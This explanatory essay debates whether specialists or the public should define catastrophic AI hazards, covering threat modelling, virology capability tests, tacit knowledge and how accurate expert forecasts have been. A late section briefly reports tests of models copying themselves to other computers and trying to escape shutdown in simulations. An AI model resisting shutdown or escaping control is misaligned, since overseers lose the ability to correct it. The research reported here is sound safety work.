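# Should specialists define catastrophic AI hazards? The case for expertise and the replies to it

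## What is the dispute over who defines AI hazards?

Before releasing a new advanced AI system, companies test it for dangers. Most check for the same few: whether it could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act on its own beyond anyone's control. The choice of dangers matters because those on the list can delay a release or lead to extra safeguards, and companies may not test for others at all.

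People disagree over who should decide which harms count as AI hazards. Critics say that AI developers and a small circle of experts now make that decision. They want some form of participatory definition, in which the people who would bear the harms, or the general public, help decide. Defenders of specialist definition reply that defining catastrophic hazards, especially those involving weapons, requires technical, security or classified knowledge, so the people who have that knowledge must do it.

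### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the evidence by 96 experts with advisers from 30 countries, uses the word for any event or activity that could cause loss of life, injury, social disruption or environmental damage. A chatbot that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is an example. Risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. The chatbot is a hazard even in a locked laboratory, but the risk is larger on the open internet because more people with bad intentions can reach it.

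Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety engineering, pointed out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that the AI literature uses "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although they have separate meanings in the fields they come from. Distinguishing hazards from risks is useful in an argument because two people can agree that something is a hazard but disagree about whether the risk is worth worrying about.

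A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. A threat model for the chatbot might list the steps a person with a little laboratory training would take, from choosing a virus to releasing it, and show where the chatbot's help would make a difference.

Developers put their conclusions into a safety framework, a published policy that states which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

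The limits in these frameworks are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. One developer promised several layers of defense once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. A risk threshold instead states how much risk is acceptable, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Some nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor operators to keep the estimated risk of certain accidents below a fixed level. Bengio and colleagues noted that AI safety frameworks typically contain no such explicit figure.

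### The case for participation

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson gave an early statement of the critics' position in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*. Lazar is a philosopher, and Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and was planning a summit on AI safety. AI companies said they were investing heavily in safety research, while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda then taking hold could not answer the critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. In Lazar's summary, this approach places the risks of an AI system within the wider social systems it is part of.

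Widening the field in this way drew an immediate objection. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor for its article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that critics were deliberately confusing terms, because preventing the end of human civilization is a different matter from the mix of people in AI-generated images. Solana had a point about vocabulary, since "safety" now covers both. But his complaint doesn't settle who should decide which of the harms in between count as safety issues.

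François, Péran and colleagues (2025) gave fuller reasons for participation in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report on the Columbia Convening. Mozilla and Columbia University hosted this meeting of more than 45 AI researchers and practitioners in San Francisco in November 2024. François and colleagues wrote that existing lists of harms are biased and likely overrepresent the views of AI developers. The lists are also so general that they miss what matters in a particular place or community. For example, *Astra* (2026), a paper on classifying AI risks, notes that Western lists omit bias by caste, a risk specific to the Indian subcontinent. Safety also depends on use, so the harms a school can accept differ greatly from those a hospital can accept. The people most affected are often outside the development process.

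François and colleagues compared the problem to car safety. A standard can protect only the driver, or also child and disabled passengers, or pedestrians as well. A larger car that suits its buyer may endanger everyone else on the road. An engineer can measure what a given bonnet does to a pedestrian's head, but that does not settle whether the standard should cover pedestrians.

It is less clear how far this applies to catastrophic hazards. The convening focused on unintended harms and deliberate misuse by low-skilled people, and left attacks by skilled adversaries for other work. The participants argued for including affected communities, but they were experts from companies, universities and civil society rather than a sample of those communities. Even sympathizers have not settled what these communities would do once included. In its account of a workshop that Lazar helped organize, Stanford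 Ethics in Society called advocacy groups a notable omission from much AI safety work but conceded that their precise role remained an open question.

Mainstream experts have also made the participatory case. In the 2025 edition of the international report, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that managing the risks of general-purpose AI "cannot be left in the hands of the scientific community alone". They reasoned that "risk" and "safety" are contested words because they leave open whose safety is at stake. They also argued that users know how chatbots are used, which helps evaluators decide what to test. For example, an evaluator who knows that voters ask chatbots where to vote will think to test whether a chatbot invents polling places. They recommended methods such as crowd audits, in which ordinary users look for harms together, but warned that differences in power make participation hard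 to carry out.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the earlier treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. They also discussed participation less, mentioning it only briefly. In 2025, a table of methods for identifying risks had a row for engagement with "relevant experts and communities". The equivalent row in 2026 is headed "Expert consultation", although its description still includes users and affected communities. The stated purpose of the narrower scope was to complement other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, so the narrowing should not be read as a change of mind. Still, the argument from lived experience is easiest to make for the harms that were dropped.

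Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro make the most recent and most severe version of the critique in *Whose Safety?* (2026). They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

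Part of that gap comes from the sorting rule. Silva and Oduro put each paper in exactly one class. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on making highly capable systems controllable and preventing misuse and catastrophe. A paper about racial harm would therefore tend to count as ethics, whatever its authors called it. Silva and Oduro acknowledged that their definitions were their main design decision. But this means the counts reflect a definition of safety and do little to show that the definition is wrong.

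Silva and Oduro's observation about safety frameworks does not depend on the sorting. Developers write these policies internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting communities, and most of the policies contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. Under NVIDIA's framework, a model that scores high enough for "unlawful discrimination at scale" goes to an independent ethics committee.

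### The specialist reply

The reply to all this has no standard text, and developers act on it more than they argue for it. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) comes closest to stating it in writing, setting out the case for expert leadership before proposing a mixture of expert and public decision-making.

Drawing on the French physicist and philosopher Étienne Klein, she wrote that science arrives at truth by testing rather than by agreement, as democracy does. Science must therefore give experts more weight than others, she argued, and the public often misreads the uncertainty that is normal in research. Her example was the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' judgment came ahead of public opinion in decisions on lockdowns. She added that AI develops faster than democratic procedures can respond, and that some high-stakes decisions need an immediate expert answer. The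 pandemic example is weaker than it looks because elected governments ordered the lockdowns. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but whether closing schools was worth it was not a question in epidemiology.

Put together from such pieces, the specialist reply runs as follows.

1. Technical knowledge: to judge whether an AI system could help to cause a catastrophe, one must understand the steps that lead to it, and few people do.
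2. Information hazards: some of the true facts on which the judgment rests would be dangerous if they spread, so an open discussion cannot include them.
3. Classified inputs: governments hold secret evidence about who wants to cause such harm and how able they are, and only people with clearance may see it.
4. Speed: AI capabilities change within months, and public deliberation takes longer than that.

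Therefore people with technical, security or classified knowledge should define catastrophic AI hazards.

The premises about technical knowledge and speed also have published support outside Ter-Minassian's work. In the 2025 report, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that evaluators of the most advanced systems need substantial and growing technical expertise, and that much of the cutting-edge work happens inside private companies. The 2026 edition supports the premise about speed, stating that the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. Neither edition concludes that specialists should decide alone, and the 2025 edition takes the opposite view. The premises about information hazards and classified inputs are reconstructions, as is the combination of all four premises into one argument. They are what a defender of specialist control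 would most plausibly add, given the nature of work on weapons, and critics can fairly ask those who hold the view for a better statement of it.

The premises do not pick out a single group of people. A retired virologist without a security clearance has the technical knowledge but cannot see the secret evidence. An intelligence officer may be able to see the evidence but lack the technical knowledge. A machine learning engineer at an AI company may know no more about growing viruses than a nurse does. A proposal that specialists should decide therefore needs to specify which specialists, and for which part of the work.

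### Four tasks under one name

Much of the quarrel comes from the phrase "defining hazards", which runs together four tasks.

| Task | The question | Example: AI help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible harms | What could go wrong? | Someone notes that a beginner might use an AI system to make a pathogen |
| Modeling how they happen | By which steps, and what would stop them? | Virologists work out where beginners usually fail and whether the system gets them past it |
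| Estimating likelihood | How probable is it? | Analysts judge how many people would try and how many would succeed |
| Deciding what is tolerable | How much of this risk is acceptable, and for what benefit? | Someone decides whether to release the system anyway |

This division follows standard practice fairly closely. In the 2025 report, Bengio and his co-authors separated identifying a risk from assessing its level and from evaluating whether that level is acceptable. They placed threat modeling under identification, but it has its own row here because it takes far more specialized knowledge than writing the first list.

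People already do some of these tasks separately. MLCommons, an industry consortium, built a benchmark called *AILuminate* (2025) around a list of kinds of hazardous content, and stated that the list was not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. The classification method in *Astra* is based on a similar idea, that people can often sort possible AI harms into kinds without being able to estimate their probability. In nuclear power, operators calculate the risk and a publicly accountable regulator sets the limit.

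The two sides often address different tasks. The caste example and the convening's complaint about biased taxonomies concern the list of hazards. Car standards that leave out pedestrians raise the question of who may impose a risk on whom, which is part of judging what is tolerable. None of these objections requires anyone outside a laboratory to model how a pathogen spreads. The specialist premises about dangerous details and secret evidence bear mainly on modeling and estimating. They give no reason why a virologist's view of an acceptable death toll should count for more than a bus driver's. To get from the four premises to a conclusion about all four tasks, a defender must also show either that the tasks cannot be separated in practice or that judging what is tolerable takes the same knowledge as judging what is likely.

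The two sides disagree over what counts as catastrophic. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, cites a definition based on "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths" and raises the question of who decides which hazards an analysis may leave out. An engineered epidemic fits that definition. Thousands of deaths spread over many years and hospitals, with a biased system contributing a little to each, may or may not fit, depending on how one counts, and expertise in weapons does not help with the counting. Silva and Oduro make this point when they argue that anti-Black racism is a catastrophe by any measure that includes its history.

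Experts sometimes settle such questions in passing. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who said in 2023 that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton is unusually qualified to say how capable AI systems may become. But calling one threat more serious also means weighing a possible future loss for everyone against a present loss for some, and his training gives him no special authority on that. He may well be right, but the judgment needs support beyond his technical expertise.

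The best argument for the specialists is that these tasks are hard to separate. For example, a company may set a capability threshold by promising stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training build a weapon. In doing so, the company lists weapons as a hazard, treats beginners as the route to harm, judges that significant help raises the danger enough to matter, and accepts whatever risk remains below the threshold. Outsiders who want a say only in how much risk to accept have to find that decision in a sentence that looks entirely technical. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model.

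## What does a threat model of a catastrophic AI risk require its authors to know?

A company that promises stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help beginners make a weapon must already have some idea of how a beginner would try to make one and where help would matter. It works this out in a threat model. According to the specialist reply, outsiders cannot do this work.

### Building the model

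*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares threat modelling to NASA's mission planning. Engineers look for failures plausible enough to be worth preventing, without trying to prove that the spacecraft will fail. Published accounts of threat modelling differ in detail, but together they suggest six steps.

1. Name an actor and a goal. A student working alone needs different help from a state with its own laboratories.
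2. Divide the route from the goal to the harm into stages.
3. Find the stage at which most attempts would fail.
4. Ask whether AI makes that stage easier than existing tools already do.
5. Choose a test that measures the help at that stage.
6. Set the result at which the developer has to act.

The third and fourth steps matter most. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) showed how to carry them out in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They took the barriers to misusing biology that a US National Academies panel had identified in 2018 and listed, for each one, the AI developments that might lower it. They also criticized evaluators for asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning", since an attacker with a competent plan still needs equipment, time and practical skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024)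 argues more generally that information causes no harm until someone has physically made and released something.

Companies do not always take these steps in full. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, criticizes Meta's framework for not identifying the individual steps of each route to catastrophe, for instance with an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever an attempt could succeed or fail. Readers of the framework also cannot tell whose knowledge went into it, and the review notes that Meta could say more about how it gets information from experts.

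Companies also differ on the sixth step, and knowing how viruses behave does not help anyone choose among their rules. Meta bases its limits on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Bengio and colleagues reported that OpenAI reserves its "High" level for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", which a model can do without uniquely enabling that harm. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a third rule. The company makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it asks whether a new model adds materially to the danger from comparable open-weight models. Under that rule, if all such models became more dangerous at the same rate, none of them would cross the line.

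### A worked example with invented numbers

Some threat models end in a number. The simplest formula is:

annual expected harm = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

In this invented example, someone attempts a biological attack once every two years, 0.2% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.002 × 100,000, or 100 deaths a year. If an AI system raises the chance of success to 0.6%, the expected harm rises to 300 deaths a year.

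The 300 deaths a year are a long-run average. The model implies one successful attack in about 1,000 years without the AI system and one in about 333 years with it, so nearly every year would have no deaths. Nobody can therefore check the estimate by waiting to see what happens, and its quality depends on the people who supply the terms.

| Term | Invented value | Who is best placed to estimate it |
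|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.5 | Intelligence analysts and scholars of terrorism |
| Chance of success | 0.2%, rising to 0.6% | Laboratory specialists, for the barriers; AI evaluators, for the help a model gives |
| Harm if an attempt succeeds | 100,000 deaths | Epidemiologists and public health planners |

Because the terms multiply, a tenfold error in any of them makes the result ten times too high or too low, so a virologist who gets the middle term exactly right can still get the total badly wrong. If easier access to advice also encouraged more people to try, raising attempts from 0.5 to 1 a year, the figure would be 600, and no test of the model's biology would show the change.

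The middle term also breaks into stages. Suppose that 80% of attackers can make a workable plan, 50% of those can get the materials, 1% of those can do the laboratory work, and 50% of those can use the result. The overall chance of success is then 0.2%. An AI system that made every plan workable would raise it only to 0.25%, and expected deaths from 100 to 125. A system that raised laboratory success from 1% to 3% would triple expected deaths. Evaluators who measure help with planning could therefore report a large effect that hardly changes the danger. To avoid this mistake, they need to know how laboratory work goes wrong.

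The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has measured a large effect at the planning stage. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people without scientific training wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version, compared with a group that had only the internet. This is strong evidence that AI helps with writing instructions, but how much that adds to the danger depends on how many would-be attackers fail because they lack good ones.

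*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by people who had worked on a test of virology knowledge, treats risk as depending on how many people have the skills, whether they intend harm, and how severe the harm would be. It concludes that AI models increase the risk by orders of magnitude, because a few hundred virologists from top programs have the skills now, whereas hundreds of millions of people use the models. This conclusion follows only if a chatbot gives its user everything a virologist can do, which the commentary does not examine. If the laboratory stage stays as hard as it was, most of those users are no more able to cause harm than before.

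### Who can tell whether an answer is right?

The best evidence for the specialists' case comes from tests of practical knowledge. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test. They wrote its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists, who based many questions on problems in their own experiments. They gave virologists questions that matched their specialties, and nobody answered a question they had helped to write or review. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in science, reports that virologists with internet access scored 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists.

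Newer models still outscore experts. In the 2026 edition of the test, experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, and Reflection AI found that the best of 13 open-weight models scored 56.4%. On a separate test about human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%. According to SecureBio, a score of 31% already beats the median expert.

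The virologists' score of 22% understates how often they are right about their own work, because they get credit for a question only if they pick every correct statement and no incorrect one. Each question offers between four and ten statements. On a question with five, a virologist who judges four correctly scores nothing.

No lay people took these tests, so the evidence about lay judgment is indirect, though persuasive. If virologists working in their own specialties, with internet access, often miss part of the answer, a panel of citizens has little chance of telling a correct answer from one that is merely plausible. But the scores also count against relying on any single expert. The answers come from specialists who wrote questions and reviewed one another's work, and individual virologists matched those answers only about a fifth of the time. A company that consulted only one virologist,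 even a very good one, would have a weak threat model.

Subject knowledge matters because an AI system can give a fluent, frightening and wrong answer. A reader who cannot spot the error may raise an alarm over useless instructions, or may dismiss accurate ones because they look dull. When AISI tests whether people can trick models into answering forbidden questions, it warns that a successful trick may not indicate risk, since the information may be inaccurate or too advanced for a novice to use. AISI scores written laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, on which anything below five lacks an essential component. It then tested some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check whether the scale was reliable.

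In a small trial by Reflection AI, twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to plan, on paper, how to recreate a virus from a past pandemic. Half used Reflection AI's model and half used a competitor's. Specialists wrote a 14-item marking scheme, leaving out several important items so that the scheme itself would not be dangerous, and another specialist marked the plans. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. One scored 56 and accounted for about 85% of its group's total. Someone without training would have had no good way to pick out that plan, so the trial depended heavily on expert marking.

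Yet an outsider with some understanding of experiments could find the trial's main flaw without knowing any virology. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But every participant had an AI system, so the trial had no comparison group working without one and could not measure help at all.

Specialists also have to interpret the scores. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports that the company's released models scored about zero on a biology test on which experts scored roughly 20%. The models had refused every question, so the score didn't measure what they knew. The choice of test can also reverse a result. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model the company tested beat the average human on a set of virology questions, but every model scored below the median of 19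 scientists with doctorates on another set, which asked for written corrections to faulty laboratory procedures. Later models may well do better. But an evaluator who ran only the first test would have reached a different conclusion from one who ran only the second, and it takes laboratory experience to judge which test is closer to the real difficulty.

### Hands-on knowledge

Written tests miss some of what a scientist knows. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice, often alongside someone who already has it, and cannot easily put into words. If most attempts fail at the laboratory stage for lack of this kind of skill, then good written advice removes less of the barrier than test scores suggest.

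Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programs as social scientists, have examined the role of tacit knowledge in state biological weapons programs. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of how policymakers treat the misuse of biology, their real-world evidence challenges common assumptions in policy debate. The same study describes research on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to develop biological weapons. The researchers suggested that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, which a trained chemist might be able to make from documents. Others think this contrast is too sharp. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that tacit knowledge matters even for using a bread machine that comes with a manual.

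*Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, a 2011 paper on bioterrorism, draws on interviews about the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, which a team of virologists had achieved and published. Even virologists who knew the system found the work hard and slow to repeat. The paper attributes success with a technology to institutional memory, social circumstances and luck as well as to materials and information. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists as a "myth" the idea that advances in biology are steadily putting it within reach of outsiders who mean harm.

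This work strengthens the case for expertise, but it also suggests that no one profession has all of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel reached their findings by studying how weapons programs worked, which is a job for historians and social scientists. A virologist in a well-run laboratory may not notice how much her work depends on the technicians, while someone who studies why programs fail is more likely to see it. A company that fills its advisory panel with laboratory scientists may therefore get the third step wrong, even though every member is an expert.

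Scholars drew most of these lessons before AI systems could give laboratory advice, and that advice may change how far the lessons apply. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. AISI reported that in mid-2025 models first outperformed experts at solving laboratory problems from photographs. In its internal studies, which it has yet to publish in detail, novices with AI help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Pannu and colleagues noted that scientists can also now pay to have machines in a distant laboratory do some of the work.

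In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found that models had exceeded expert baselines on computer-based tests, but that tacit knowledge and physical work were still substantial barriers in controlled studies in real laboratories.

The tests may partly explain the gap. To measure tacit knowledge, OpenAI collected more than 100 laboratory procedures from experts who had carried them out, chose procedures that were not available online, and kept 52 of the best, with three questions on each. But even with this careful selection, if a scientist can write down a question and its answer, some of the knowledge was not so tacit. *The Modified Imitation Game*, a paper on measuring expertise, distinguishes between people with contributory expertise, who can do the work, and people with interactional expertise, who have spent enough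 time among practitioners to discuss the work fluently but cannot do it themselves. A high score on a written test is better evidence of interactional expertise, while an attacker needs someone with contributory expertise.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument from technical knowledge is strong for biology, even allowing for these complications, and much of it also applies to chemistry. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, recommends that the institutes testing AI copy the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the treaty banning such weapons. The paper calls for moving this kind of expertise "from the margins to the centre" of AI safety governance. If such expertise is now at the margins, many of the people defining these hazards are specialists in AI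 who lack the knowledge that the specialist reply depends on. The argument is stronger still for nuclear weapons, because governments hold much of the relevant expertise, keep the details secret and test models on them in private.

For cyberattacks, expertise is needed at a different point, in designing the test. To test a model's hacking ability, AISI builds a network of computers and hides short pieces of text in it, called flags, which the model can reach only by breaking in. Designing such a network takes great skill, but anyone can see whether the model has found the flag. Experts also put the results in terms that outsiders can use. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need, and found that the best models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks by late 2025, up from about 10% in early 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in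 2026, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend.

Even a low test score takes expertise to interpret. AISI raised one leading model's score by nearly ten percentage points in two weeks by improving the tools and instructions around it, so a low score can reflect the tester's effort as much as the model's ability. Experts have also found it hard to link test performance to real-world harm. Bengio and colleagues noted that reports of real attacks rarely show with confidence whether AI made the difference.

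The argument is weakest for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Even the term "threat modeling" fits badly. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) pointed out that the term implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling", a step-by-step account of how a source of risk leads to harm.

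Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have the abilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them in that way, and an environment that lets them do so. Specialists in virology could agree on an answer key, but experts on AI do not agree on which abilities, or how much of each, the first condition requires. They disagree even more about the outcome. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

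AI specialists know relevant things that outsiders do not. AISI tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and success on its tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Reflection AI placed models in simulated jobs where they could try to escape a shutdown, and found that several scored zero for misconduct only because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Someone had to read the records closely to see that the zeros were not evidence of good behavior. But these findings are about how models behave in tests. Nobody has shown that self-copying is the stage at which a system would otherwise fail to escape control, so the third step of the threat model is still a matter of judgment. AI researchers have no past catastrophe of this kind to draw on, whereas a virologist can say that beginners fail at a certain point because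 she has watched them fail there.

Other routes to catastrophe lie outside the laboratory. Bales examined a polycrisis, in which AI causes several harms at once, such as disinformation, surveillance and lower wages, and these worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe. His model rests on three claims: that there will be several such harms, that they will interact, and that the total will be large enough. He also assumes that no single government or company will dominate the world and that change will be slow enough for people to respond. Assessing these claims requires economics, political science and history, and some experience of how people react when they lose work or stop trusting the news. Most of the evidence is neither secret nor dangerous to discuss, and a reader with no training in biology or computing can follow the argument and say where it fails.

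## How accurate have expert judgments of these risks been?

The specialist reply relies on the assumption that people who can build a threat model also judge the risk well. But a specialist can know how laboratory work goes wrong and still misjudge how often beginners will fail, or how soon an AI system will be able to help them. In the judgments that researchers have compared with events, experts underestimated how fast AI models would improve on tests and overestimated how much 2025 models would help beginners in a laboratory.

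### Forecasts of epidemics and of AI

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and staff of biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of them knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity. The institute also recruited 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments.

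The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the estimate would change if AI gained each of thirteen abilities. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

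Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that planned around the panel's dates would have been at least five years late.

The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% is harder to check. If it was right, the danger rose fivefold while the people who had predicted the rise still thought it was years away. But at least four months after o3's result, the institute put a similar question to 77 other forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps few of the forecasters knew about o3's score, or perhaps the score seemed less alarming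 once a model had achieved it and no epidemic had followed. Either way, 1.5% is a weak basis for policy.

Events will not soon show which estimate is more accurate, because the world would have to go about 250 years without such an epidemic before the record favored the lower one by twenty to one.

Forecasts about AI itself can be checked sooner. The institute also asks a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader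 replied that GPT-5.2 had solved five of fifteen problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three of those five. This is a fair objection to one small test, but the institute had found the same underestimation in an earlier study of three other benchmarks.

Expert forecasts of AI progress again looked too low in spring 2026. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record when the survey opened was an hour and a half, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, which maintains this measure, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

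### A trial with beginners

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory comes from a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone and without instruction on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

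The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

Other results leaned in the AI group's favor. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By that estimate, if 20 in 100 beginners would succeed at a task without AI, about 28 would succeed with it, though the interval runs from 15 to 52.

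The results of Hong and colleagues' trial are compatible with AI slightly hindering people and with AI more than doubling their success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommended a stricter method called equivalence testing, in which researchers state in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect of that size. Their example was a fivefold increase. If one accepts the pooled analysis, which Hong and colleagues designed after seeing the results, its upper limit of 2.62 rules out a fivefold increase but not a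 doubling. Statistics cannot determine which of these thresholds is better.

The trial also covered only part of a threat model. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and let participants do the tasks separately. But a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and would probably try harder than a paid student. The trial did not examine how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die if one succeeded. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

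The trial does count against the claim that the AI of mid-2025 made most beginners competent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concluded only that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect."

### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the trial's main result before anyone knew it. The last column of the table divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

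| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues were right to call the differences noisy, since there were only 17 virologists. Still, it is striking that the virologists, who knew the work best, expected nearly a third of untrained beginners to complete it unaided. One possible reason is that people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it was at first.

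The virologists did better than the superforecasters at predicting the proportional difference AI would make, which is what an AI company most needs from a threat model. They expected the smallest proportional difference, and their ratio of 1.3 is very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' pooled model gave for the core tasks. This may be luck, and dividing one median by another is a crude way to calculate the ratio.

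The planners also misjudged the difficulty of growing cells. They expected it to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half the internet group managed it. Laboratory expertise is supposed to contribute to a threat model mainly by identifying the stage at which most attempts fail, and here the experts were wrong about at least one stage.

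Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Newer models, older evidence

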